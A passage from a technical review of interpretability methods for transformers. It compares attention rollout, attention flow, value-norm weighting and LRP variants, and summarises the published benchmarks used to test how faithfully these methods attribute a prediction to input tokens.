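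They propose two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. Both start from each layer's attention matrix W, averaged over heads, and add the residual connection:

A = ½W + ½I

The identity matrix I represents what each position keeps of its own residual stream. Attention rollout treats the entries of A as proportions. It multiplies them along each path from an input token to the output position and adds up the paths, which is equivalent to multiplying the matrices of all the layers. Attention flow treats the entries as the capacities of connections and computes the maximum flow between the output position and each input token, so the flow along a path is limited by its smallest capacity.

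Suppose a prompt has three tokens and the model has two layers. In layer 1, position 2 puts 0.6 of its attention on position 1 and 0.4 on itself, while position 3 attends only to itself. In layer 2, position 3 puts 0.8 on position 2 and 0.2 on itself. If the residual connection counts as much as attention, position 2's weights in layer 1 become 0.3 on position 1 and 0.7 on itself, and position 3's weights in layer 2 become 0.4 on position 2 and 0.6 on itself.

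| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, layer 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Flow | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The raw weights don't show the influence of token 1, which reaches the output through position 2. The flow values add up to more than 1 because the method computes each token's maximum flow separately, as if no other token used the same connections.

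In the verb experiment, rollout raised the correlation at the last layer from 0.29 to 0.71 and flow raised it to 0.70, both only slightly better than the raw weights of the first layer. On DistilBERT, a sentiment classifier, Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Flow also takes a lot of computation. Doubling the length of a prompt multiplies the computation by about 16, compared with 4 for rollout, and *AtMan* (2023) rules out flow for large language models.

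Both methods leave out the value vectors and the MLPs. They also assume that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, so rollout gives attention half the credit even when a head adds a vector only a tenth as long as the one already in the residual stream. In a decoder, both methods favor early tokens because more positions can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders, where every position can attend to every other, and recommend correcting for this bias before using the methods on a decoder. When *AtMan* applied rollout to a decoder that takes both images and text, the last two image patches received large scores regardless of the picture's content. The paper suggests that the decoder's limit on which positions each token can attend to may be the cause.

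Rollout does not depend on the class or next token being explained, so it gives the same map for a prompt whichever output one wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) therefore treats it as a readout of how a vision transformer routes information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" only for the propagation that rollout defines, which may not match what happens to the hidden states.

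### Adding the value vectors

A token with a large attention weight but a short value vector contributes little to a head's output. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measure the length of the vector that a head adds from each position, ‖aⱼoⱼ‖, where aⱼ is the attention weight and oⱼ is the value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix.

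An analysis of BERT on 992 text sequences from Wikipedia measured the lengths of the vectors that the attention weights multiply. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. The vector lengths explain this, because the separator's vector tended to be shorter when the token received more weight. The rank correlation was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Since a head's weights must sum to one, a head with nothing useful to add can put them on a token whose vector is almost zero.

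BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Word rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight, so a heatmap of the weights would not show this.

The lengths also gave better results than raw weights in a German-to-English translation model, where Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word with the highest-scoring German word. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% with lengths and 29.8% with raw weights. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 60.4% and 68.5%.

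However, a vector's length doesn't depend on its direction. If the output direction is (1, 0) and two tokens add (3, 0) and (0, 4), the second vector is longer but contributes nothing to the logit. The vector (−3, 0) is as long as (3, 0), but it lowers the logit instead of raising it. Replacing the length with the dot product with the output direction fixes both problems and gives the split by position used in direct logit attribution.

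### Adding a chosen output

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines attention with a chosen class. For each attention matrix, its method computes the gradient ∇A of the class score and the relevance R that LRP assigns to the weights. It multiplies the two entry by entry, sets negative results to zero, averages over heads and adds the identity matrix:

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

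It then multiplies these matrices across layers, as rollout does. The scores now depend on the class, and they reflect the MLPs because both the gradient and the relevance pass back through them. But the final multiplication still reduces each pair of positions to a single number per layer.

In the small attention head described earlier, tokens a and b have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 1 and 6. If the head's output is the class score, the product of gradient and relevance is 0.2 for a and 1.8 for b. Token b gets nine times as much as a, compared with 1.5 times under CP-LRP, because its value enters both the gradient and the relevance.

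The paper criticises rollout for failing to separate positive from negative contributions. Its method multiplies gradient by relevance and sets negative products to zero to remove the negative contributions. This does not always work, because two negative factors have a positive product. If a's value were −1, a would lower the head's output by 0.8, but the gradient and relevance of its attention weight would both be −1, so a would get a score of +1. When the clipping works, it removes the evidence against the class, which someone explaining a logit difference would want to see.

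Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, keep this method but discard the relevance of most heads. They retain only heads that tend to attend along one of four grammatical relations, such as from a verb to its subject, and heads whose highest weight falls on the same relative position more than 80% of the time. This selects heads by where they attend rather than by their effect on the output. The heads that Gao and Gao found copying labels from matching examples would probably fail both criteria, even though they contributed much of the answer.

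| Method | Value vectors | MLPs | Chosen output | Negative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | No | No | No | No |
| Rollout and flow | No | No | No | No |
| Weights times vector length | Length only | No | No | No |
| Attention with gradients and relevance | Yes | Through the gradient and relevance | Yes | Mostly set to zero |
| CP-LRP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The dispute over attention as explanation

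Two papers from 2019 disagree over whether attention weights can explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing them should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference. Most of their models were bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read the text in both directions and produce one hidden state per word. A single attention layer then averaged these states for the classifier.

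The attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, their average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47 with gradients and between 0.05 and 0.44 with leave-one-out, depending on the dataset and class. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients was between 0.48 and 0.84, so the mixing of words in the LSTM's hidden states is a likely cause of the weak agreement. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), attention weights correlated more strongly with the importance of intermediate states than with that of the input words, which supports this explanation.

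Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the prediction stayed the same. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When a patient had the diagnosis, a few words clearly indicated it, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

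The small head would give such a result if a and b both had a value of 2, because its output would then be 2 for any attention weights. The experiment therefore partly tests how similar the hidden states are in their effect on the classifier. When their effects are similar, a heatmap that singles out one word is misleading, because the weights did not determine the answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the search for alternative weights. The model learned its attention layer together with its other layers, but the search picked new weights separately for each text, and no trained model had produced them. They also argue that a valid explanation need not be the only one.

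They ran four tests of their own on LSTMs that choose between two classes. They trained models with uniform attention weights to find out whether attention was needed at all, and retrained the same model with eight random seeds to see how much the weights vary by chance. They also trained a complete adversarial model, which imitates the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. Finally, they fixed the weights from each model in a simple network that looks at each word without its context, and measured how well that network could learn the task. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

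| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
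| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On two further datasets of news texts, uniform attention weights lowered the LSTM's score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets because a model that does not need attention cannot show whether attention explains its outputs. Different random seeds produced similar weights on SST but very different ones for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those patients less remarkable.

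The adversary matched the original model's accuracy on all four remaining tasks with clearly different attention weights, though it could not move the weights as far from the original's as the text-by-text search had. On three of the four tasks, the adversary's weights were much less useful to the simple network than the LSTM's weights were.

The LSTM's weights therefore identify informative words, but this doesn't show that the LSTM relied on them, since a human reader's list of important words might help the simple network just as much. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which describe what the model did. They defend attention mainly as a plausible explanation and concede that the adversaries are a warning to anyone who wants a single faithful one, so the two papers disagree less about faithfulness than their titles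 suggest.

Later papers disagree about how much the trained adversary proves. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that the adversary has to repeat the original model's mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. Failing to find very different weights is therefore weak evidence that none exist. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not produce different weights with this method for question answering or natural language inference. A choice between two classes is easier to reproduce because the output is a single number, so how freely the weights can vary seems to depend on the task.

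Neither side tested a transformer. The result for BERT's separator token shows that a transformer's attention weights can also change with little effect on the output, but because the vectors are short rather than because they are similar. Transformers also mix information over many layers, and a residual connection carries information past every head. The 2026 review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* still calls the difference between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation an active research question.

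### Why the methods disagree about the small head

| Method | a | b | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 | The proportion in which the head mixed the values |
| CP-LRP | 0.8 | 1.2 | What each value added at those weights |
| AttnLRP | 0.12 | 0.6 | Half of that, plus a share for the token's key |
| Leave-one-out | −4 | +1 | The change that the token's presence made |

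Attention ranks a above b, but CP-LRP reverses the order because it also accounts for the values, and b's value is six times a's. Both methods give 0.8 for a only because a's value is 1. If both values doubled, CP-LRP's shares would double along with the head's output, but the attention weights would stay the same.

Only leave-one-out includes the full change in the attention weights when a token is removed. This changes a's score from 0.8 to −4, because b takes over a's attention, and b's from 1.2 to 1, because a takes over b's. AttnLRP also accounts for the fact that attention to a lowers the output, but it estimates this effect from the local slope of the softmax and then halves it twice, so a's total remains slightly positive.

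### What attention shows that CP-LRP takes as given

Attention weights show directly where a head read from. In the earlier prompt asking for Maria's job, they would show that the head read from her entry and not the others, which helps explain how the model found the answer.

Small attention weights are often more informative than large ones. A large weight may fall on a short vector, as with BERT's separator token, but a head takes almost nothing from a position with a weight of 0.001 unless the vector there is enormous. Attention weights are therefore useful for ruling out a direct contribution from a position. They don't rule out the word at that position, because earlier layers may have mixed its information into other positions.

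Attention patterns also help describe what a head usually does. If a head always attends to the previous token, or to the subject of a verb, its role is recognisable before anyone measures its effect on a logit. To explain why it attends to one position rather than another, one could start LRP from the difference between its scores for the two positions, as with a router's choice between two experts.

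### An instruction that models often ignore

Attention patterns can also suggest a wrong explanation of a failure. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, on prompts that forbid the obvious answer, such as a question about the capital of France with the instruction not to use the word "Paris". Rana ran 2,500 prompts with and without the instruction. With the instruction, the model still used the forbidden word on 624 of them.

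One hypothesis was that naming a forbidden word prompts the model to say it. The first version of the paper supported this with attention weights, reporting that in 87.5% of failures the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "do not". But it did not report how often this happened when the model followed the instruction. Rana reran all the experiments for the corrected version, which reported the pattern in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. The pattern was slightly more common in successes, so it cannot explain the failures.

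Direct logit attribution did separate the two groups. The table shows what the last layer added to the forbidden word's logit when the instruction was present. It covers the 903 prompts on which the model gave that word a probability of at least 80% without the instruction.

| Part of the last layer | Failures | Successes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | +12.43 | +9.66 | 2.77 |
| Attention | −0.78 | −1.18 | 0.40 |

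Without the instruction, the two groups had nearly identical contributions. With the instruction, the heads pushed slightly less against the word in failures, and the MLP pushed considerably more towards it.

This comparison has a built-in bias, which Rana partly acknowledges. A failure is by definition a case where the forbidden word scored highly, so some component had to contribute more to it. But the definition does not guarantee that most of the last layer's difference would come from the MLP. The analysis also decomposes a single logit, not a logit difference, so part of the MLP's 2.77 may have raised competing words too.

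The figures also don't show that the failure began in the MLP, because the MLP responds to whatever earlier heads wrote into the residual stream. To test this, Rana took 250 prompts and replaced activations at the answer's position with those from the run without the instruction. Replacing one layer's attention output changed the word's probability by at most 0.10. Replacing the whole residual stream after layer 26, the second to last, raised the probability by 0.24 in successes, and replacing it after layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15 in failures. The stream therefore carries the instruction's effect by these layers, but several attention layers could have put it there together. The attention measure is also an average over layers, so it could hide a few heads that treat "do not" differently.

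The results come from one model and one-word answers. *Don't Think of the White Bear* examined the same kind of failure in nine models and found that the forbidden word rebounded most after distracting text on related meanings, while repetition helped suppress it. The behaviour therefore probably isn't unique to Qwen, but this doesn't establish that late MLPs cause it in the other models.

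## Tests on input tokens against gradient and perturbation methods

Attention weights, LRP and leave-one-out gave conflicting results for the small attention head, although each calculation was correct. To compare such methods on real models, researchers remove tokens in the order a method ranks them, correlate its scores with leave-one-out, or check whether its top-ranked tokens match evidence known in advance. A method that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another.

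### What the tests measure

The removal test that Achtibat and colleagues used to compare LRP rules on images also works for text. It replaces tokens one at a time with a baseline value, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measures the area between the two curves of the model's output. A random ranking scores about zero, and a negative score means removing the supposedly irrelevant tokens did more damage than removing the supposedly relevant ones.

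Correlation with leave-one-out uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. You et al. hide one token at a time with the attention mask, measure the change in the predicted class's logit, and compute the Pearson correlation between these changes and a method's scores. This test treats the effect of removing a token on its own as its true importance, which is a poor standard when either of two words is sufficient for the prediction.

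The third kind of test requires a task where the evidence is known. Achtibat and colleagues used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages in which annotators have marked the answer. They checked how often the highest-scoring token fell inside the answer, and how well the positively scored tokens overlapped with it. They concede that a model may also use other parts of the passage, but consider the test good enough to show a trend. However, a faithful explanation fails this test whenever the model got the right answer for the wrong reason.

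Removing tokens also creates texts that the model never saw in training. Deleting "good" from "the film was not good" leaves the fragment "the film was not", and the output then partly reflects how the model handles fragments. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, warn that a model's predictions on such inputs may not follow the reasoning it used for the full sentence. Leave-one-out has the same problem to a lesser degree because it removes only one token.

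Using the area between two curves only partly solves the problem. Both runs remove tokens at the same rate, but two texts with the same number of gaps can still be unnatural in different ways. The choice of baseline value also affects the result.

### AttnLRP's results in 2024

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with gradient, attention and perturbation methods on models that were current in early 2024. The table shows the area between the removal curves for image classification, film reviews and next-word prediction on Wikipedia. For question answering, it shows the proportion of cases in which the top token was in the answer, with the overlap in brackets. Higher values are better throughout.

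| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2-7B, film reviews | Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| Gradient×input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 (0.24) | 0.05 (0.09) |
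| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.08) |
| Rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | not run | not run | not run | not run |
| CP-LRP | 6.06 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients computed on several noisy copies of the input. Rollout with gradients weights each attention matrix by the gradient of the chosen output before multiplying the matrices. AtMan suppresses a token's attention weights instead of deleting the token, then measures the change in the output. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of inputs with different parts missing. On the vision model, both LRP variants use the γ rule.

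AttnLRP had the best score in all three removal tests. Ordinary gradient×input did little better than a random order on Llama 2, and rollout did worse than random on both text tasks. Rollout with gradients came second on Wikipedia, almost two points ahead of CP-LRP.

AttnLRP also found the answer most often on Mixtral, but AtMan's scores overlapped better with the answer (0.83 against 0.72). AtMan did poorly in the removal tests on film reviews, so its success seems to depend on the evidence being a short, contiguous piece of text. Rollout with gradients usually gave its top score to a correct token on Mixtral, but it also gave positive scores to many tokens outside the answer.

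CP-LRP found the answer in only half the cases on Mixtral but in 91% on Flan-T5-XL, where AttnLRP was three points ahead. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to Mixtral's gated MLPs and its expert layers, which contain a softmax. They cite an ablation of the model's components as evidence. If they are right, the rule for attention explains only part of AttnLRP's advantage, and results from ordinary transformers may understate how much the choice of LRP variant matters in mixture-of-experts models.

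On the vision model, the two variants differed by only 0.13, and both beat KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's accuracy depends on how many samples it uses, so exact Shapley values might still rank image regions at least as well as LRP.

These tests come from the paper that introduced AttnLRP. The paper tuned the settings of SmoothGrad, AtMan and the rollout methods on part of the data, which makes the comparison fairer to those methods. Independent tests have produced a less uniform ranking.

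### The cost of one explanation

A perturbation method that handles tokens one at a time needs a forward pass for each, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 passes. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, whatever the prompt's length. Recomputing activations during the backward pass instead of storing them all saves memory but adds a second forward pass. According to Achtibat and colleagues, memory then grows only with the square root of the number of layers. Perturbation needs no additional memory, so it remains an option when a model barely fits on the hardware. KernelSHAP needs many more passes, so Achtibat and colleagues ran it only on vision models.

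Huang and Chan timed several methods on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gradient×input took 0.63 seconds per review, and integrated gradients with 16 steps took 6.45 seconds. ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a second language model, took 17.5 seconds. Value Zeroing, which runs the model again for each token, took 45.2 seconds. Huang and Chan did not time LRP, but it needs the same number of passes as gradient×input, so it should take roughly as long.

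### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues tested how models choose between singular and plural verbs. They collected 29,000 natural sentences and used a grammar parser to identify each verb's subject. Using only sentences on which the model was right, they explained the logit of the verb form it chose minus the logit of the other form. The table gives the percentage of these sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

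| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not run | not run | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient×input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
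| Random | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP was clearly the best method on the Llama models. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit was best, and CP-LRP also beat AttnLRP. On BERT-base, AttnLRP tied with the size of the gradient, although the gradient was slightly ahead by average reciprocal rank (0.718 against 0.705). AttnLRP led on BERT-large. The size of the gradient ignores the embedding and treats every token as positive evidence. It was barely better than random on Llama, so its success on BERT doesn't justify using it on other models.

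Gradient×input did about as well as a random ranking on GPT-2 Small and moderately better on GPT-2 XL and Llama. On BERT it did much better than random, but a random ranking does badly there because the inputs contain more tokens.

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of the methods changes between model families. LXT's warning about GPT-2's mostly negative logits does not account for AttnLRP's weaker result on that model, because Arras and colleagues explained a logit difference that is positive in every sentence. On Llama, the marker that opens the text may be a factor. In the five heatmaps they show for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both this marker and the subject, and when the marker ranks first, the subject must rank second to be in the top two.

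The ranking of methods also depends on the metric. When Arras and colleagues measured what fraction of the positive relevance fell on the subject, CP-LRP overtook ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models, though by only 0.407 to 0.402 on the larger one. Another metric requires positive scores for tokens in the subject and zero or negative scores for all others. Both LRP variants and ALTI-Logit did worse than random on it. The size of the gradient scored 0.041 on BERT because it is never negative, so it counts as correct only on the 4% of tokens in the subject. Arras and colleagues conclude that this metric rests on a false assumption. Other words in a sentence can support the right verb form, so a positive score outside the subject need not be an error.

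Label errors can affect scores even more than the choice of metric. On GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit's average reciprocal rank rose from about 0.60 on Ferrando and colleagues' mislabelled benchmark to 0.81 on the new benchmark from Arras and colleagues. This increase is twice the gap between ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP on the same model. Arras and colleagues also removed invalid and trivial sentences, so the labels may not account for the whole increase.

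### Correlation with leave-one-out on BERT

You et al. compared the two LRP variants on BERT-base models trained to classify sentiment in single sentences from SST and full film reviews from IMDB. They measured the correlation with leave-one-out and the area between the removal curves.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
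| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlated with leave-one-out much more strongly than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP did slightly better in the removal test. On IMDB, their correlations with leave-one-out were almost equal, and CP-LRP did better in the removal test. Both variants did much better than integrated gradients and rollout on every measure.

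The difference in the SST removal scores is too small to favour AttnLRP. You et al. also mixed the variants, applying CP-LRP's attention rule in some layers and AttnLRP's in the others. The removal score was 0.98 with AttnLRP's rule in the first layer and CP-LRP's in the other eleven. Switching the first layer to CP-LRP's rule lowered the score to 0.79 and left the correlation at 0.52. That drop in the removal score is almost five times the difference between the two complete methods.

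On SST, the correlation with leave-one-out depended mainly on the rule used in the middle and later layers. Using CP-LRP's rule only in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, a higher value than using that rule in every layer gave. This supports the view that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes much of its disagreement with leave-one-out. The result is somewhat surprising because hiding a token also redistributes attention to the other tokens, an effect that AttnLRP is designed to estimate and CP-LRP leaves out. At least on these sentences, the estimate seems to have added more error than information.

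The IMDB results are less clear, because applying CP-LRP's rule in only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 but raised the removal score from 6.36 to 6.67. The same change can therefore improve an attribution method by one standard and make it worse by the other.

You et al. divided each text's scores by their sum before correlating them, which may also have affected the correlations. A negative sum reverses the sign of every score, and therefore of that text's correlation. This would lower the average most for methods whose scores often have a negative sum.

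### How the tests can reverse a ranking

Leave-one-out scored lower than both LRP variants in the removal tests, and its score on IMDB was less than half of AttnLRP's. Redundant words are a likely reason. Suppose a model's output is 2 if a review contains "great" or "superb", plus 0.5 if it contains "fun". With all three words, the output is 2.5. Removing only one of "great" and "superb" changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both of them zero and gives "fun" 0.5. Shapley values give 1 to "great", 1 to "superb" and 0.5 to "fun".

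| Scores used for the ranking | Output as the most relevant words go first | Output as the least relevant words go first | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2.5, 2, 2, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5, 2, 2, 0 | +1 |

The removal score here is the sum of the outputs in the third column minus the sum in the second. Shapley values do best on the removal test, although their correlation with leave-one-out is −1. Long reviews usually contain many words that express the same verdict, which is consistent with leave-one-out doing poorly on IMDB.

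The two tests also used different units on IMDB. In the removal test, You and colleagues removed blocks of 16 neighbouring tokens to save time, but for leave-one-out they hid single tokens. A method that finds the right sentence but the wrong word in it loses little in the first test and a lot in the second.

Even within the removal test, the two curves can rank methods differently. On SST, the output stayed higher under CP-LRP when the least relevant tokens were removed first (1.00 against 0.88), but fell further under AttnLRP when the most relevant were removed first (0.05 against 0.22). This means CP-LRP was better at identifying words that had little effect on the classifier's output, while AttnLRP was better at finding the words with the most effect. For someone who wants a short list of decisive words, the curve for removing the most relevant tokens first is more useful than the area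 between the two curves.

### Controlling how much of the text remains

Removing a fixed number of tokens ignores how large each score is. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test that treats a token's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps each token with that probability, and the comprehensiveness test removes it with that probability. "Removing" means setting the embedding to zero. The change in the model's output is the Hellinger distance between the next-token probabilities before (p) and after (p′):

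d = √( Σ (√p − √p′)² ) / √2

If d₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, the two scores are

sufficiency = max(0, d₀ − d) / d₀  and  comprehensiveness = d / d₀

Huang and Chan found that this test is biased toward methods with higher average scores. These methods keep more of the text, and a model does better with more text regardless of the quality of the scores. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18 and Value Zeroing 8. Random scores reached a sufficiency of 0.132, and none of the established methods exceeded 0.089.

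Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep 1.5 of three words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keeps 1.07 words on average without changing the order of the scores. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

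They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, with three classification and two text-generation datasets. Most methods now beat random scores on sufficiency, but only when the test kept more than about half of the text. It is unclear whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the most important words badly. On the 70B model, the last layer's raw attention weights had the best average sufficiency, at 0.619, compared with 0.595 for gradient×input and 0.510 for random scores. In the comprehensiveness test on that model, gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did slightly worse than random.

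Huang and Chan also propose Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with the similarity of queries and keys. It had the best average comprehensiveness on each of the three models. That result is weaker than it looks, because they chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses separately for each model and dataset, based on its scores on the same measures. On one of the two smaller models, raw attention and Value Zeroing would also be ahead of it if the average left out one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the scores were several times larger than elsewhere.

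The evaluation did not include any version of LRP, but its design could be used to test the difference between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. On the two smaller models, Huang and Chan ran the tests twice, first letting the model recompute its attention weights after the removal and then keeping the weights from the original text. In the small attention head, removing a token's value while keeping the weights changed the output by exactly the share CP-LRP assigned to it. This suggests that CP-LRP would do relatively well with the original weights, and that AttnLRP would gain only when the model recomputes them. With the original weights, gradient×input and two other gradient methods did well on sufficiency, and several methods consistently beat raw attention.

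Huang and Chan's correction makes the comparison between methods fairer, but as they acknowledge, setting embeddings to zero still produces inputs unlike natural text.

### Marker genes as known evidence

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict a cell's type from the genes active in it. Biologists already know marker genes for many cell types, which provides a different source of known evidence. The Cell2Sentence models, language models with 410 million to 2 billion parameters, read a cell as a list of gene names ordered from most to least active. The other model, scGPT, combines each gene's name with its activity level.

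Ranking genes by activity is a demanding baseline because marker genes are often among the most active. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that LRP ranked the markers much higher than this baseline did on both kinds of model. For closely related types of blood cell, LRP also ranked them higher when the prediction was correct than when it was wrong. They compared LRP only with activity and random rankings, so the results do not show whether it finds markers better than gradient methods do.

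LRP assigned most of the relevance to genes early in the list, especially on the largest Cell2Sentence model. The attribution alone does not show whether this is because the model relies on position or because the most active genes, which come first, are the most informative.

The researchers then trained a model to predict how switching one gene up or down affects the others. They used simulated cells with 128 genes and a fully known network of which gene regulates which. Relevance passed back to the switched gene's activity in unchanged cells identified that gene's direct targets slightly but significantly better than chance. The chance baseline was 999 randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of connections.

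With real cells, researchers know only a few of the true connections. To simulate this, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues considered only the six genes that responded most to each change. LRP did better than in controls where they chose the targets at random or swapped the results of different changes, but no better than on the rewired networks. It had found genes that respond strongly, but not which of them the changed gene regulates directly. The researchers could not have seen this from the two weaker controls alone.

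The model may have caused part of the failure. Its overall error was 0.855, worse than the 0.606 from predicting the average response. If a model has not learned the network, a faithful explanation of the model should not reproduce the network. Poor agreement with known evidence therefore does not, alone, show whether the problem is in the model or the attribution method.

### Explaining failures on realistic benchmarks

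Most of these tests use short texts and correct predictions. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied AttnLRP to the mistakes of small Qwen3 models on four current benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MATH (mathematics), EvalPlus (programming) and GAIA2 (multi-step tasks with tools). The GAIA2 prompts averaged 12,374 tokens, so leave-one-out would need over 12,000 forward passes to explain a single mistake.

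For each failure, Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which the answer went wrong and for an alternative that would have led the model back to a correct answer. Four language models proposed which token was wrong, and people checked the proposals. The team then explained the logit of the wrong token minus that of the alternative. Only about 196 of 926 failures had a suitable pair of tokens with a logit difference above 1. The results provide little evidence about the other failures, including those that develop gradually over many steps.

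In one example, the prompt asks for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B writes a comma. AttnLRP gave the word "commas" in the instruction clearly negative relevance for Qwen3-4B but no negative relevance for Qwen3-0.6B. Tan and colleagues call this kind of failure underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

The analysts could plausibly explain most of the selected failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus from the heatmap alone. They could not explain many of the failures on MATH, even after tracing relevance through the layers. For example, the 0.6B model continued "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" with 0 instead of 1. No token in the prompt is responsible for this mistake, because the model calculated the power incorrectly.

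In a removal test, masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to change the model's prediction. This is better evidence of a faithful explanation than plausibility, since a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. The test shows that the top tokens mattered to the output, but not that the analysts were right about why.

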